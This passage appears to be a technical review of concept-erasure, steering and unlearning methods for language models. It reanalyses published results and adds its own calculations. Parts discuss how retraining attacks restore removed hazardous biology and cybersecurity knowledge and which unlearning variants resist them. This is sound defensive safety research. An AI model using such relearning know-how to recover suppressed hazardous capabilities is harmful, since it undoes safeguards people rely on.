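| IGBP | 5.8 | 36 | 10 | 7.0 | 40 | 13 |
| Obliviator | 0.0 | 15 | 15 | 0.0 | 2 | 2 |
| AmbCE++ | 1.4 | 20 | 15 | 2.2 | 3 | 1 |
| MANCE | 1.2 | 40 | 32 | 4.3 | 40 | 23 |
| MANCE+ | 0.4 | 40 | 34 | 2.2 | 22 | 17 |
| MANCE++ | 0.7 | 39 | 35 | 0.5 | 19 | 15 |

With weakly correlated controls, MANCE++ clearly beats the linear methods. On smiling, for example, it removes all measurable leakage, while INLP leaves 22.3 points and LEACE leaves 30.3. It also removes all measurable leakage on "Male", but so do AmbCE++ and Obliviator. The controls for "Male" are narrow eyes, blurriness, straight hair, a receding hairline and pale skin. If several of these are rare, they would hardly show any damage.

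With strongly correlated controls, INLP brings 26 attributes to chance and MANCE++ brings 15. MANCE++ leaves less on average, 0.5 points against 5.8 for INLP, but its average excludes the 21 attributes for which it has no acceptable edit. On the 19 attributes that both methods cover, INLP leaves 0.9 points and MANCE++ leaves 0.5 (own calculation), a difference of about one photograph in 300.

Under a three-point limit, MANCE++ covers 34 attributes and leaves an average leakage of 2.6 points, while INLP leaves 3.9 on the same 34 (own calculation). This gap is much smaller than with weakly correlated controls. For "Male", MANCE++ leaves exactly as much leakage as LEACE, so the confined rounds did not reduce it within the limit, although the correlation between the labels may make that unavoidable.

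The results also show that few of the 40 CelebA attributes can distinguish good erasers from mediocre ones, probably because many of the attributes are rare. LEACE by itself reaches chance on 16 attributes and INLP on 26, so any advantage over INLP in the number of attributes at chance must come from the remaining 14.

### What AmbCE++ changes

AmbCE++ is the main evidence for the Manifold Constraint Hypothesis. It begins with LEACE and CovMatch, like MANCE++, and then follows the gradient of a nonlinear probe for 60 rounds. Write g for that gradient, scaled to length 1. Instead of projecting g into a tangent space, AmbCE++ updates each vector by

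x′ = x − 29.31 (g·x) g.

Avitan and colleagues argue that using the average multiplier of MANCE++ makes the two methods' steps the same size, so the steps differ only in direction.

That argument is wrong. MANCE++ caps the length of each step and so has a separate multiplier for every vector, but AmbCE++ has no such cap. Its step has length 29.31 |g·x|, so it grows with the component it is meant to remove. AmbCE++ also drops the weighting by singular values, so the comparison changes the subspace, the weighting and the step length all at once.

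The missing cap could more than double the mean squared displacement. In a typical text setting, a tenth of the multipliers were below 14 and a tenth were above 45. Suppose half the vectors have a multiplier of 14, half have 45, and MANCE++ moves them all the same distance m. Applying the average multiplier, 29.5, to every vector would move the first half by 2.1m and the second half by 0.66m, making the mean squared displacement 2.4 times as large (own calculation). This assumes that the vectors have equally large components along g and u. If the components along g are smaller, the first step of AmbCE++ could instead be shorter than that of MANCE++.

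Later rounds create a larger problem because each step multiplies the component along g by 1 − 29.31 = −28.31. If g stays the same, the component is about 800 times as large after two rounds and about 4 × 10¹¹ times as large after eight, when a new probe takes over (own calculation). MANCE++ would instead move the vector back and forth across the hyperplane u·x = 0 by the same distance each time. A nonlinear probe's gradient changes as the vectors move, so neither calculation predicts the exact path, but nothing in the AmbCE++ formula stops the vectors from moving ever further away.

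Such steps don't erase the concept even in the simplest case, where the probe is linear. There, g is the same for every input, and the update is an invertible linear map unless the multiplier is 1, which would delete the direction. After an invertible update, a newly trained linear probe can be just as accurate as before (own calculation).

The results fit this explanation. AmbCE++ starts from vectors that LEACE and CovMatch have already edited, so one would expect it to leave less leakage than those two edits alone. The table gives gender leakage in six models under the three-point limit.

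| Model | LEACE and CovMatch | AmbCE++ | IGBP | MANCE++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.5 | 15.8 | 5.4 | −0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.9 | 28.2 | 4.1 | 0.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.5 | 30.3 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.6 | 28.6 | 8.1 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 7.4 | 15.4 | 15.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4.0 | 15.0 | 19.5 | 0.0 |

In all six, the unconfined rounds made gender easier to read. The most extreme case is sycophancy in Mistral-7B, where AmbCE++ leaves 36.7 points of leakage and LEACE and CovMatch leave no measurable leakage. AmbCE++ also covers only 30 of the 39 text settings under this limit, compared with 38 for LEACE and CovMatch, so in at least eight settings its own steps damaged the control concept too much.

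IGBP is a better guide to what unconfined steps can achieve, because it moves each vector only as far as the probe's estimated boundary. It leaves much less gender leakage than AmbCE++ in four of the six models, without using LEACE or CovMatch. MANCE++ still does better than IGBP in all six. But IGBP stops early by its own rule and trains its probes differently, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the subspace either.

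### The missing experiments

Separating the effect of confinement from everything else would take a few variants of MANCE++ with the same preparation, probes and number of rounds.

| Variant | What it would test |
|---|---|
| A step of length 0.1R along the full gradient, where R is the average distance to the neighbours | Whether confinement helps when the displacement is equal |
| A random subspace with as many directions as the tangent space | Whether the tangent directions are special or any restriction helps |
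| The leading principal components of the whole dataset | Whether the directions need to be local |
| The directions in which the neighbours vary least | Whether high variance is what makes a direction safe |
| Exponents α = 0 and α = 2 | Whether the gain comes from the projection or from the weighting |

The most urgent is the equal-displacement test, which needs only a small change to the formula:

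x′ = x − 0.1R · sign(g·x) · g.

If this variant matched MANCE++, the per-vector cap would explain MANCE++'s advantage over AmbCE++, and the tangent space would be unnecessary. If it did clearly worse, that would be the first good evidence that the direction matters.

A random subspace is a useful second comparison. If the hypothesis is right, edits along tangent directions will do less damage than edits along random ones for the same reduction in leakage, and edits along low-variance directions will do the most. The steering method COAST rests on the opposite assumption about variance, so this experiment would also help decide between the two assumptions.

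Global components would take much less computation than local ones, since a single decomposition could be used for every vector in every round. The variant with α = 0 keeps the tangent space but treats its directions equally. It is needed to tell whether MANCE++ works because it excludes most directions or because it favours the high-variance ones among those it keeps.

These experiments need little compute. At the speed that Avitan and colleagues report for Qwen2.5-1.5B, running one variant on all 39 text settings would take about five hours on one GPU (own calculation), although larger models would take longer. It would also help to report how far the edited vectors are from natural ones.

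### Where the evidence for a manifold is strongest

Confining edits to the manifold helps most on gender, where the texts fill an estimated 365 to 461 dimensions and the restriction is weakest. If confinement were responsible for the results, it should help most on sycophancy, whose texts fill only an estimated 34 to 53 dimensions. But LEACE and CovMatch, which ignore the manifold, already achieve nearly all of the improvement on sycophancy.

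This mismatch doesn't refute the hypothesis. Sycophancy leaves no room for improvement, so a test on it can't reveal a benefit even if one exists. A 461-dimensional subspace is still a real restriction in a model with thousands of dimensions. A fair test would need a concept whose representations occupy few dimensions and whose nonlinear leakage remains after matching the means and the main differences in variance.

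Even a reliable estimate of 34 dimensions would describe only the natural representations. It wouldn't show that moving a vector outside those dimensions harms other concepts. Small movements outside the manifold may have little effect on later layers or a strong one, and finding out requires an experiment that edits the vectors.

### Steering along curves

The steering experiments in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* do edit vectors. They cover weekdays, months, letters and ages. The paper reduces activations from layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B to 64 principal components, then fits a curve to them. It fits another curve to the model's ordinary output probabilities and measures how far the outputs stray from that curve during steering.

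| Task | Distance from natural outputs, steering along the curve | Distance from natural outputs, straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Steering along the curve kept the outputs 2.8 times closer to natural ones, on average, than straight-line steering did, and it moved the model's answers through the days in order. Straight-line steering made the answers jump between days that aren't neighbours.

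This is good evidence that leaving the region of natural activations can disturb a model's output. It doesn't support confining edits to the leading principal components, because the curve and a straight line between two of its points both lie within the same 64 components, and only the curve follows the natural activations. The benefit here comes from following the curve. Confining edits to a fixed subspace can't ensure that, and MANCE only approximates it with short flat steps.

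Both paths also begin and end at the same points, so the comparison concerns the states in between, whereas erasure depends on where the vectors end up. Suppose the seven weekdays lie evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. Moving every vector to the centre hides the day with a mean squared displacement of 1, but takes the vectors off the circle. Moving every vector to Monday also hides the day and keeps the vectors on the circle, but the mean squared displacement is 2 (own calculation), and the model would presumably behave as if every question were about Monday. In this example, the edit that looks more natural may well cause more errors in the later layers.

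The experimenters also ran the test in reverse. They searched for activations that would make the outputs follow the natural curve, and compared the resulting path with the curve of natural activations. For weekdays the fit had an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line, and for ages the values were 0.47 and 0.24. Because they confined this search to the first 32 of the 64 components, the result can't show that the best paths lie in leading components.

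One of their experiments comes closer to measuring selectivity. They placed arbitrary words on a 5 × 5 grid and gave the model sequences that moved at random between neighbouring words. The activations formed a curved sheet that matched the grid. Steering along one dimension of the sheet changed the model's position in that dimension and had little effect on the other, so the first dimension serves as the target concept and the second as the control. Straight-line steering again made the model jump towards the endpoint. But they did not train new probes to test what could still be read from the activations after steering, and the two coordinates of a grid are much easier to separate than gender and occupation. They also say that more abstract concepts, including sycophancy, remain untested.

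### Learning the geometry instead of fitting a curve

In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) tried to follow the geometry of activations without using class averages or specifying the order of the days. They trained an encoder, a network that maps activations to a smaller space, to place activations close together if they lead to similar output probabilities. They then steered along the shortest path under this learned distance. They assume only that a low-dimensional approximation is useful, not that a true smooth manifold exists.

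On the same four tasks, the method reliably made the model give the intended answer. At the end of the path, the probability of that answer was 1.4 to 5.7 times as high as with the better of the two older methods. Outputs along the path were also more natural for weekdays and months, by factors of 12 and 2.4. For letters and ages, which have more possible answers, the outputs were less natural than with the better older method, even though the path reached its target.

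The result most relevant to confinement is that the advantage appeared only when the encoder received all 4,096 coordinates of the activations. Oozeer and colleagues also tried a range of encoders on the first 64 principal components, and those did not reproduce it. A likely reason is that a direction can have low variance and still influence the output, so the leading components can omit directions that matter to later layers. Any eraser that discards low-variance directions may have the same problem, but this result doesn't test one directly, because the method aims for a particular answer and has no control concept.

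### Edits within leading components

Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) confined their edits to a fixed set of principal components in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, a study of verb bias. Verb bias is the degree to which a verb favours one sentence structure over another, such as "gave her a book" over "gave a book to her". They collected 2,200 steering vectors from Llama-2-13B, whose activations have 5,120 dimensions, using sentences with 22 verbs. Adding one of these vectors to the activations makes the model more likely to use the structure of the original sentences.

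The edit changes the verb bias encoded in a steering vector:

1. Reduce the vectors to their first 50 principal components and rescale each component to variance 1.
2. Fit a regression that predicts verb bias from the rescaled components.
3. Choose the components with the largest regression coefficients, usually five.
4. Make the smallest change to those components that gives the desired prediction, and convert the result back to 5,120 dimensions.

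With the unedited vectors, the model preferred a structure more when the verb favoured it. Reversing each verb's bias reversed this relationship, and giving all verbs the same bias removed it, so the edits changed something the model uses.

The procedure is close to LEACE. If the regression is ordinary least squares and the edit uses all 50 components, setting every vector's predicted value to the average is exactly LEACE within the 50-component subspace. The rescaling moves the vectors along their covariance with the label, and the regression determines how far (own calculation). The match is only approximate in the study, which used a different regression for verb bias and edited towards extreme values. But its experiment with equal biases is much like erasure, and there the effect on the model disappeared even though any verb bias outside the 50 components remained.

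Zhou and colleagues found no significant difference in the intended effect between editing one component, five components or all 50 in the subspace. Editing fewer components might still have changed the side effects, but they had no control concept to measure them with. They also didn't compare the 50 components with the full space, so the experiment doesn't show that restricting the edit to those 50 was useful.

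Zhou and colleagues describe principal component analysis as a practical form of regularisation that the method doesn't strictly require. With 2,200 vectors in 5,120 dimensions, the covariance matrix has no inverse, and with only 22 different values of verb bias, an unrestricted regression can fit accidental differences between verbs. Keeping 50 components makes the regression more stable. This is a good reason to confine the readout direction when data are scarce, but it would apply even if the representations filled the whole space evenly. Shrinking the covariance matrix addresses the same problem without excluding any direction. They leave a systematic comparison with methods such as LEACE to later work.

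## Weight edits that avoid or whiten common directions

MANCE moves representations along directions in which natural data vary a lot. Several methods for removing knowledge from a language model's weights do almost the reverse. They compute an ordinary training update from the material to be forgotten, then delete or shrink the update's components along high-variance directions.

### Why a weight update spreads

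Most of these methods edit the MLP layers, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately. Such a layer multiplies the representation a of a token by a weight matrix W. During training, backpropagation also gives each token t an output gradient g_t, which is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The gradient with respect to the weights is a sum of products,

G = Σ_t g_t a_tᵀ.

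Suppose we add a single product g aᵀ to W. For another input, with representation b, the layer's output then changes by

(g aᵀ) b = g (a·b).

The update reads the component of b along a and moves the output along g, so a is a readout direction in the sense used for rank-one edits. Only inputs perpendicular to a keep the same output, and the larger an input's component along a, the more its output moves.

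Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, measured this overlap in Llama-3.2-1B. The weight update that would unlearn "The capital of France is Paris" had a cosine similarity of 0.84 with the update for "The capital of Spain is Madrid". For two single-token updates, this cosine is the product of the cosine between the representations and the cosine between the output gradients (own calculation), so both must have been at least 0.84. The Paris update overlapped by only about 10% with updates for facts such as "Water contains hydrogen". It also overlapped little with updates for some translations of the Paris fact, such as Russian (16%) and Portuguese (4%). The Paris update would therefore damage the Madrid fact far more than it would remove the Paris fact in Russian.

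One remedy is to block changes to the individual weights that would harm a third fact, here the capital of Italy. With this method, the damage to the Madrid fact was still 33% of the intended effect on a paraphrase of the Paris fact. Blocking whole rows and columns of the update g aᵀ reduced it to 5%. Each row corresponds to one coordinate of g and each column to one coordinate of a, so the damage is concentrated in particular rows and columns. But a coordinate usually helps encode several things at once, which is a reason to work with principal components instead.

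### CIR: deleting the common components

Sondej and Yang assume that whatever many of the forget texts share is probably not specific to any one fact. Their method, CIR, works as follows:

1. Run the texts to be forgotten through the model and collect a and g for every token at each MLP layer being edited.
2. Compute the average and the leading principal components of the representations, and do the same for the output gradients.
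3. From each vector, delete the component along the average, then those along the principal components. CIR deletes 24 principal components from the representations and 36 from the gradients.
4. Form the weight update from what remains.

It recomputes the components after every pass through the texts, because they drift as the weights change.

The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity. After an attacker retrained the model on related facts, the remaining drop in accuracy was 80 times as large with CIR as with the best competing method on biology, and 30 times as large on cybersecurity. Sondej and Yang stopped CIR when the model's loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%, but allowed a 3% rise for the competitors. The ratios are large mainly because the competitors lowered accuracy so little. Accuracy can't fall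 by more than 100 points, so the best competitor on biology had lowered it by at most 1.25 points (own calculation).

CIR was introduced with a new loss function, but another experiment separates their effects. With an older loss applied to layers 6 to 12, accuracy on the cybersecurity questions after retraining was 57.2% without CIR and 43.7% with it. Switching to the new loss lowered it further, to 37.4%. Deleting common components therefore accounted for about two thirds of the total drop. Deleting anywhere from 12 to 48 components gave similar results, but deleting only the average performed poorly.

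### The best update under a bound on harm

CIR deletes a component completely or keeps it completely. A smoother rule follows from asking which update does the most to the material to be forgotten for a given amount of harm to other text. Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, state the answer without deriving it:

ΔW ∝ Σ_g⁻¹ G Σ_a⁻¹,

where G comes from the forget texts, and Σ_a and Σ_g are the covariances of the representations and of the output gradients on retained text.

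To first order, a change ΔW raises the loss on the forget texts by ⟨G, ΔW⟩, the sum of the products of corresponding entries. On a retained token it changes the loss by gᵀΔWa. If the model already fits the retained text as well as it can, these changes average to zero, and the harm appears only at second order. The usual approximation to that second-order term is half the mean squared change. If one also treats a and g as independent and centred, the harm is

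½ E[(gᵀΔWa)²] = ½ tr(ΔWᵀ Σ_g ΔW Σ_a).

Now let Y = Σ_g^(1/2) ΔW Σ_a^(1/2). The harm becomes ½‖Y‖², and the effect on the forget texts becomes

⟨Σ_g^(−1/2) G Σ_a^(−1/2), Y⟩.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, for a given length of Y, the effect is greatest when Y is a multiple of Σ_g^(−1/2) G Σ_a^(−1/2). Converting back to ΔW gives the formula (own derivation). LEACE's readout comes from the same inequality.

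In a two-dimensional example of the input side, the update g qᵀ has a fixed output direction g and a readout q to be chosen. The retained representations have covariance Σ_a = diag(100, 1), and the input to be forgotten has representation a = (10, 3). The update moves that input's output by q·a and a typical retained output by √(qᵀΣ_a q), both in units of the length of g (own calculations).

| Readout | q | Effect on the forgotten input | Disturbance of retained inputs | Effect per unit of disturbance |
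|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw, a | (10, 3) | 109 | 100.0 | 1.09 |
| Half-whitened, Σ_a^(−1/2)a | (1, 3) | 19 | 10.4 | 1.82 |
| Whitened, Σ_a⁻¹a | (0.1, 3) | 10 | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| Top component removed | (0, 3) | 9 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The raw update depends mostly on the first coordinate, where retained inputs also have large values. Whitening nearly triples the effect per unit of disturbance. Deleting the top component achieves 95% of what whitening does, and half-whitening only 58%.

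Deletion does well here because the forgotten input is only one standard deviation from zero along the first coordinate but three along the second. If its representation were (40, 3), it would be four standard deviations from zero along the first coordinate, and whitening would give 5.00, the raw update 4.02 and deletion still 3.00 (own calculation). Deleting common directions is therefore worse than leaving the update unchanged when the forgotten input stands out along them.

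### RepSelect: shrinking instead of deleting

RepSelect estimates the common directions from a weight gradient, which training computes anyway. In its standard form it has four steps:

1. Train a small temporary add-on to the model (a LoRA adapter) on the forget texts, so that behaviour the model normally suppresses shows up in its representations.
2. With the adapter active, add up the weight gradient G over all the forget texts.
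3. Compute the 512 largest singular values s₁, s₂, … of G with their singular vectors, and shrink G along those vectors on both the input and the output side.
4. Change the weights once by a multiple of the result, and discard the adapter.

On the input side, shrinking replaces each representation by

a′ = a − Σᵢ (1 − s_min/sᵢ)(a·vᵢ)vᵢ,

where vᵢ is the i-th singular vector on the input side and s_min is the smallest of the 512 singular values. The component along vᵢ shrinks by the factor s_min/sᵢ. Directions outside the 512 stay as they are, which avoids full whitening's problem with small, badly estimated variances.

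This is the linear variant. A quadratic variant uses the factor s_min²/sᵢ² instead. Both are soft edits that shrink components, whereas CIR makes a hard edit that deletes them. *RepSelect* doesn't compare its variants with hard deletion under otherwise equal conditions, so it doesn't settle which approach is better.

Let G be the gradient on retained text. If the output gradients of retained tokens have mean zero and are independent of each other and of the representations, the expected value of GᵀG is proportional to the second moments of the representations (own calculation). The squared singular values of G can then stand in for variances. So with singular vectors from retained text, the linear variant half-whitens each side of the update within the leading directions, and the quadratic variant fully whitens it. The approximation is rough. In one comparison, the 50 leading directions from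 the forget gradient overlapped by 65% with the 50 leading principal components of the representations.

The main experiments take the singular vectors from the forget gradient itself, so linear shrinking on one side makes all 512 leading singular values equal to s_min. Shrinking on both sides turns each sᵢ into s_min²/sᵢ, so the strongest of the 512 directions becomes the weakest (own calculation).

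After RepSelect and a retraining attack, Llama-3.1-8B gave the correct answers to the WMDP biology questions a probability of 3.8%, compared with 14.8% for NPO, a standard unlearning method, and 16.8% for the original model. The edits were held to the same small limit on changes in the model's predictions on Wikipedia text. When Sondej and colleagues allowed RepSelect 30 times as much change, the answer probability fell to 0.5%, but accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU dropped from 71% to 49%.

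### Comparing variants and variance bands

Sondej and colleagues compared ways of shrinking the update on three models and five kinds of material: hazardous biology, cybersecurity, facts about famous people, sycophancy and advice on abusing animals. They measured how probable the unwanted answers were after retraining.

Every variant did better than the unmodified update except the one that took its singular vectors from retained text and shrank only the gradient side. Quadratic shrinking on both sides, also with singular vectors from retained text, was the best or close to it in all 15 combinations, and shrinking both sides beat shrinking either one alone in 14 of them. This two-sided quadratic variant approximates Σ_g⁻¹GΣ_a⁻¹, so the result agrees with the derivation. Sondej and colleagues recommend it, though their main results come from linear shrinking based on the forget texts.

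The source of the singular vectors matters most with quadratic shrinking. For famous people, sycophancy and animal abuse, retained text was the better source in all three models. For example, Qwen3.5-9B's probability of recalling facts about famous people was 23.8% with retained text and 37.5% with the forget texts. On the WMDP questions, the two sources differed by at most 0.8 points. The source may matter more with quadratic shrinking partly because shrinking both sides of the forget gradient this way turns sᵢ into s_min⁴/sᵢ³ (own calculation), which suppresses the strongest directions far more than any bound on harm requires. With linear shrinking, the forget texts tended to be the better source.

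In another experiment, Sondej and colleagues kept only one band of components in the update, such as everything beyond the first 1,024. Keeping lower-variance bands generally removed more of the unwanted answers, and retraining restored less of what had been removed. The exception was Qwen3.5-9B with the animal-abuse data, where keeping high-variance bands removed more at first but retraining restored more. In that case, high-variance bands were the better choice if only the model's ordinary behaviour, without retraining, matters.

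The exception fits a limitation that Sondej and Yang acknowledge for CIR. A single fact is rare, so the directions that many texts share are probably irrelevant to it. But a tendency such as deceptiveness can affect a large share of texts, so its own direction may be one of the leading components. The representation (40, 3) above shows what is lost when such a component is deleted.

In *RepSelect*'s measurements, each leading direction distinguishes forgotten from retained text better than each minor one does, although the paper describes the low-variance directions as the ones specific to the forgotten material. At layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, the ten leading components of the forget texts account for 19.3% of the variance in those texts and 4.5% in retained biology texts, a ratio of 4.3. For components 300 to 400, the ratio is 1.4. The minor directions matter because there are so many of them.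 If one treats the components as uncorrelated in the retained text and adds up these ratios over the first 400, the ten leading components contribute only about 6% of the total (own calculation). Removing those ten from an update therefore loses little, whereas a raw update keeps them at full strength and disturbs a great deal of other text.

### The minor-components study

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, tracked representations before unlearning, after unlearning and after retraining. Ordinary unlearning changed them mostly along the leading principal components. Retraining then reversed a large part of the change along those components, often more than 90%, but a much smaller part of the change along the minor ones.

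They explain this with a linear approximation of training, in which the share of a change that retraining reverses after T steps is

1 − exp(−cσ²T),

where σ² is the variance along the component and c is a constant. For two components with variances 100 and 1, by the time retraining has reversed 99% of the change along the first, it has reversed only 4.5% along the second (own calculation). The argument assumes an attacker who uses ordinary gradients. Dividing the gradient by the variance would make all components recover at the same rate (own calculation). Sondej and colleagues tried attackers who shrank or deleted the leading components of their own updates, and these recovered less from RepSelect than ordinary retraining did, so the linear picture is incomplete.

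Xiao and colleagues' remedy, minor component unlearning (MCU), deletes the average and the leading components from the representations inside the loss function, while CIR deletes them from the vectors that form the update. The two can therefore be combined, and the results for Llama-3.1-8B on the cybersecurity questions show what each contributes. "MLP Breaking", the loss function that Sondej and Yang introduced with CIR, pushes the outputs of MLP layers away from their original directions. Accuracies are in per cent, and guessing gives 25.

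| Method | MMLU accuracy | Loss on Wikipedia text, relative to the original | Accuracy on hazardous questions | The same after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1 | 1.000 | 57.6 | – |
| MLP Breaking | 61.8 | 1.132 | 27.3 | 55.8 |
| MLP Breaking and MCU | 60.4 | 1.105 | 26.0 | 52.0 |
| MLP Breaking and CIR | 65.0 | 1.001 | 20.2 | 37.2 |
| MLP Breaking, CIR and MCU | 64.7 | 1.001 | 25.9 | 31.6 |

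CIR accounts for nearly all of the improvement in selectivity. It restores MMLU accuracy and nearly eliminates the damage to Wikipedia text, while MCU alone does neither. MCU probably falls short because projecting inside the loss doesn't confine the weight update. The gradient still has to pass back through the layer, and the update still depends on the full representation a.

MCU's contribution is resistance to retraining, but one of the measures used overstates it. Xiao and colleagues emphasise the gap between accuracy before and after retraining, which narrows from 17.0 to 5.7 points when MCU is added to CIR. Half of this narrowing comes from higher accuracy before retraining, 25.9% instead of 20.2% (own calculation). Accuracy after retraining is the safer measure, and adding MCU lowers it by 5.6 points.

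The study also compares subspaces of equal size, a control that is missing for MANCE. On the cybersecurity questions, MCU with the average and 31 leading components deleted gave 31.6% after retraining. Deleting 32 components from further down the ranking gave 36.9%, and deleting 32 random directions gave 37.6%, about the same as CIR alone. On biology, with eight directions, the corresponding figures were 26.4%, 29.3% and 29.7%. The leading directions therefore matter, at least for resistance to retraining. MMLU accuracy and the loss on Wikipedia text were nearly the same in every case, so this control gives no evidence that the choice of subspace in the loss affects selectivity.

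### Whitening in image generators

In a text-to-image generator, cross-attention layers multiply the embedding of each prompt token by a matrix W₀ and pass the result on to the image. To erase a concept with embedding c, one can change the matrix so that c produces some harmless output v\*, while the embeddings p₁, p₂, … of retained concepts keep their outputs. Unified Concept Editing does this by least squares, minimising

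‖(W₀ + ΔW)c − v\*‖² + Σⱼ ‖ΔWpⱼ‖².

Setting the derivative with respect to ΔW to zero gives a closed-form answer:

ΔW = (v\* − W₀c) cᵀN⁻¹, with N = ccᵀ + Σⱼ pⱼpⱼᵀ.

The rank-one update changes outputs along v\* − W₀c, in proportion to the embedding's inner product with N⁻¹c. If R = Σⱼ pⱼpⱼᵀ is invertible, N⁻¹c is parallel to R⁻¹c, because N = R + ccᵀ and the added term changes only the length of the result. The update therefore uses the whitened readout direction, with the whitening computed from the retained concepts (own calculation).

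With R = diag(100, 1) and c = (10, 3), the edit moves c's output 91% of the way to v\*. The output for a retained embedding at (10, 0) moves a tenth as far as c's, but would move 92% as far if the readout were c itself (own calculation). Another option is to prevent the update from reading the leading retained directions at all. This protects them exactly but loses any evidence about c along them, as with deletion in the earlier table.

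CARE, the method of Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, brings retained covariance to activation editing. It leaves the weights alone and edits the value vectors in cross-attention, which carry the content of each prompt token into the image. Let t be the value vector of the target and let the M rows of B be the value vectors of retained concepts. CARE computes

d = (BᵀB/M + γI)⁻¹ t

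and removes each value vector's component along d, with a gate that leaves vectors unlike t almost unchanged. The parameter γ works like shrinkage. A very large γ makes d parallel to t, which gives an older method, AdaVD, while a small γ protects retained directions more strongly.

Unlike Unified Concept Editing, CARE uses the whitened direction d both to measure a vector's component and to change the vector. If the matrix to be inverted is diag(100, 1) and the target is t = (10, 3), then d = (0.1, 3), and the full edit turns the target into (9.9, −0.3) (own calculation). The first coordinate, which represents what the target shares with retained concepts, barely changes. This is intended, because a cartoon dog shares its line style with other cartoons, but the erasure succeeds only if what remains no longer depicts the target.

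Upman and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They measured how well images still matched the name of the erased concept and how far images of other concepts drifted (the FID score). Lower is better for both. Erasing Snoopy reduced its match score from 28.5 to 19.4, compared with 20.3 for AdaVD. All five other concepts also drifted less than with AdaVD; Mickey Mouse, for example, drifted 4.4 instead of 5.7. When they erased Snoopy and Mickey together, other concepts again drifted less, but protecting shared structure made Mickey harder to remove, with a match score of 22.6 compared with 19.9 for AdaVD.

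PISCES (2025) chooses directions without using variance. It breaks the vectors stored in a language model's MLP weights into features from a learned dictionary, picks the features that correspond to the target concept, and subtracts them from the weights. These features can be common or rare, so the target doesn't have to lie in low-variance directions, but the dictionary must have features specific to the target. Subtracting a feature that also represents other concepts harms those concepts, whatever the feature's variance.

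### Why this need not contradict MANCE

RepSelect favours low-variance directions and MANCE, through its exponent α, favours high-variance ones, but the two methods use these directions differently. In a weight update g qᵀ, the input direction q determines which inputs the edit affects. If q has low variance on retained text, most retained inputs have a value near zero along it and barely change. In MANCE, the representation itself moves along the high-variance direction. With retained covariance diag(100, 1), a movement of 3 units is 0.3 standard deviations along the first coordinate and 3 along the second (own calculation). The two preferences are therefore compatible, since an edit can use the second coordinate as its input direction, so that it affects few inputs, and move representations along the first, so that the affected ones stay among natural values.

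LEACE already treats the readout v separately from the direction u in which the activation is changed, because it whitens only the readout. When a rank-one activation edit is folded into the next weight matrix A, the resulting weight update has v as its input direction and Au as its output direction (own calculation). The findings about the input side of weight updates are therefore relevant to the choice of v, while MANCE's hypothesis is about u.

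RepSelect and MANCE could still conflict on the output side. RepSelect shrinks the output directions along which retained gradients are large, meaning those to which the model's loss is sensitive. MANCE moves vectors mainly along directions in which representations vary. If the loss is most sensitive along the directions of greatest variance, as the steering method COAST in effect assumes, then MANCE moves vectors where movement does the most harm. Measuring loss sensitivity and variance in the same layer would show how often this happens.

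The methods are also tested differently. Avitan and colleagues train new probes for a property, such as gender, that every biography reveals to some extent. The unlearning studies test whether a model can still produce particular answers, and whether retraining brings them back. MANCE would fail a retraining test because it leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who has them can run the model without the edit. RepSelect might fail a probe test, because an update that avoids the leading directions can stop a model from giving an answer without removing the evidence from its representations. Sondej and colleagues did not train probes to check this.
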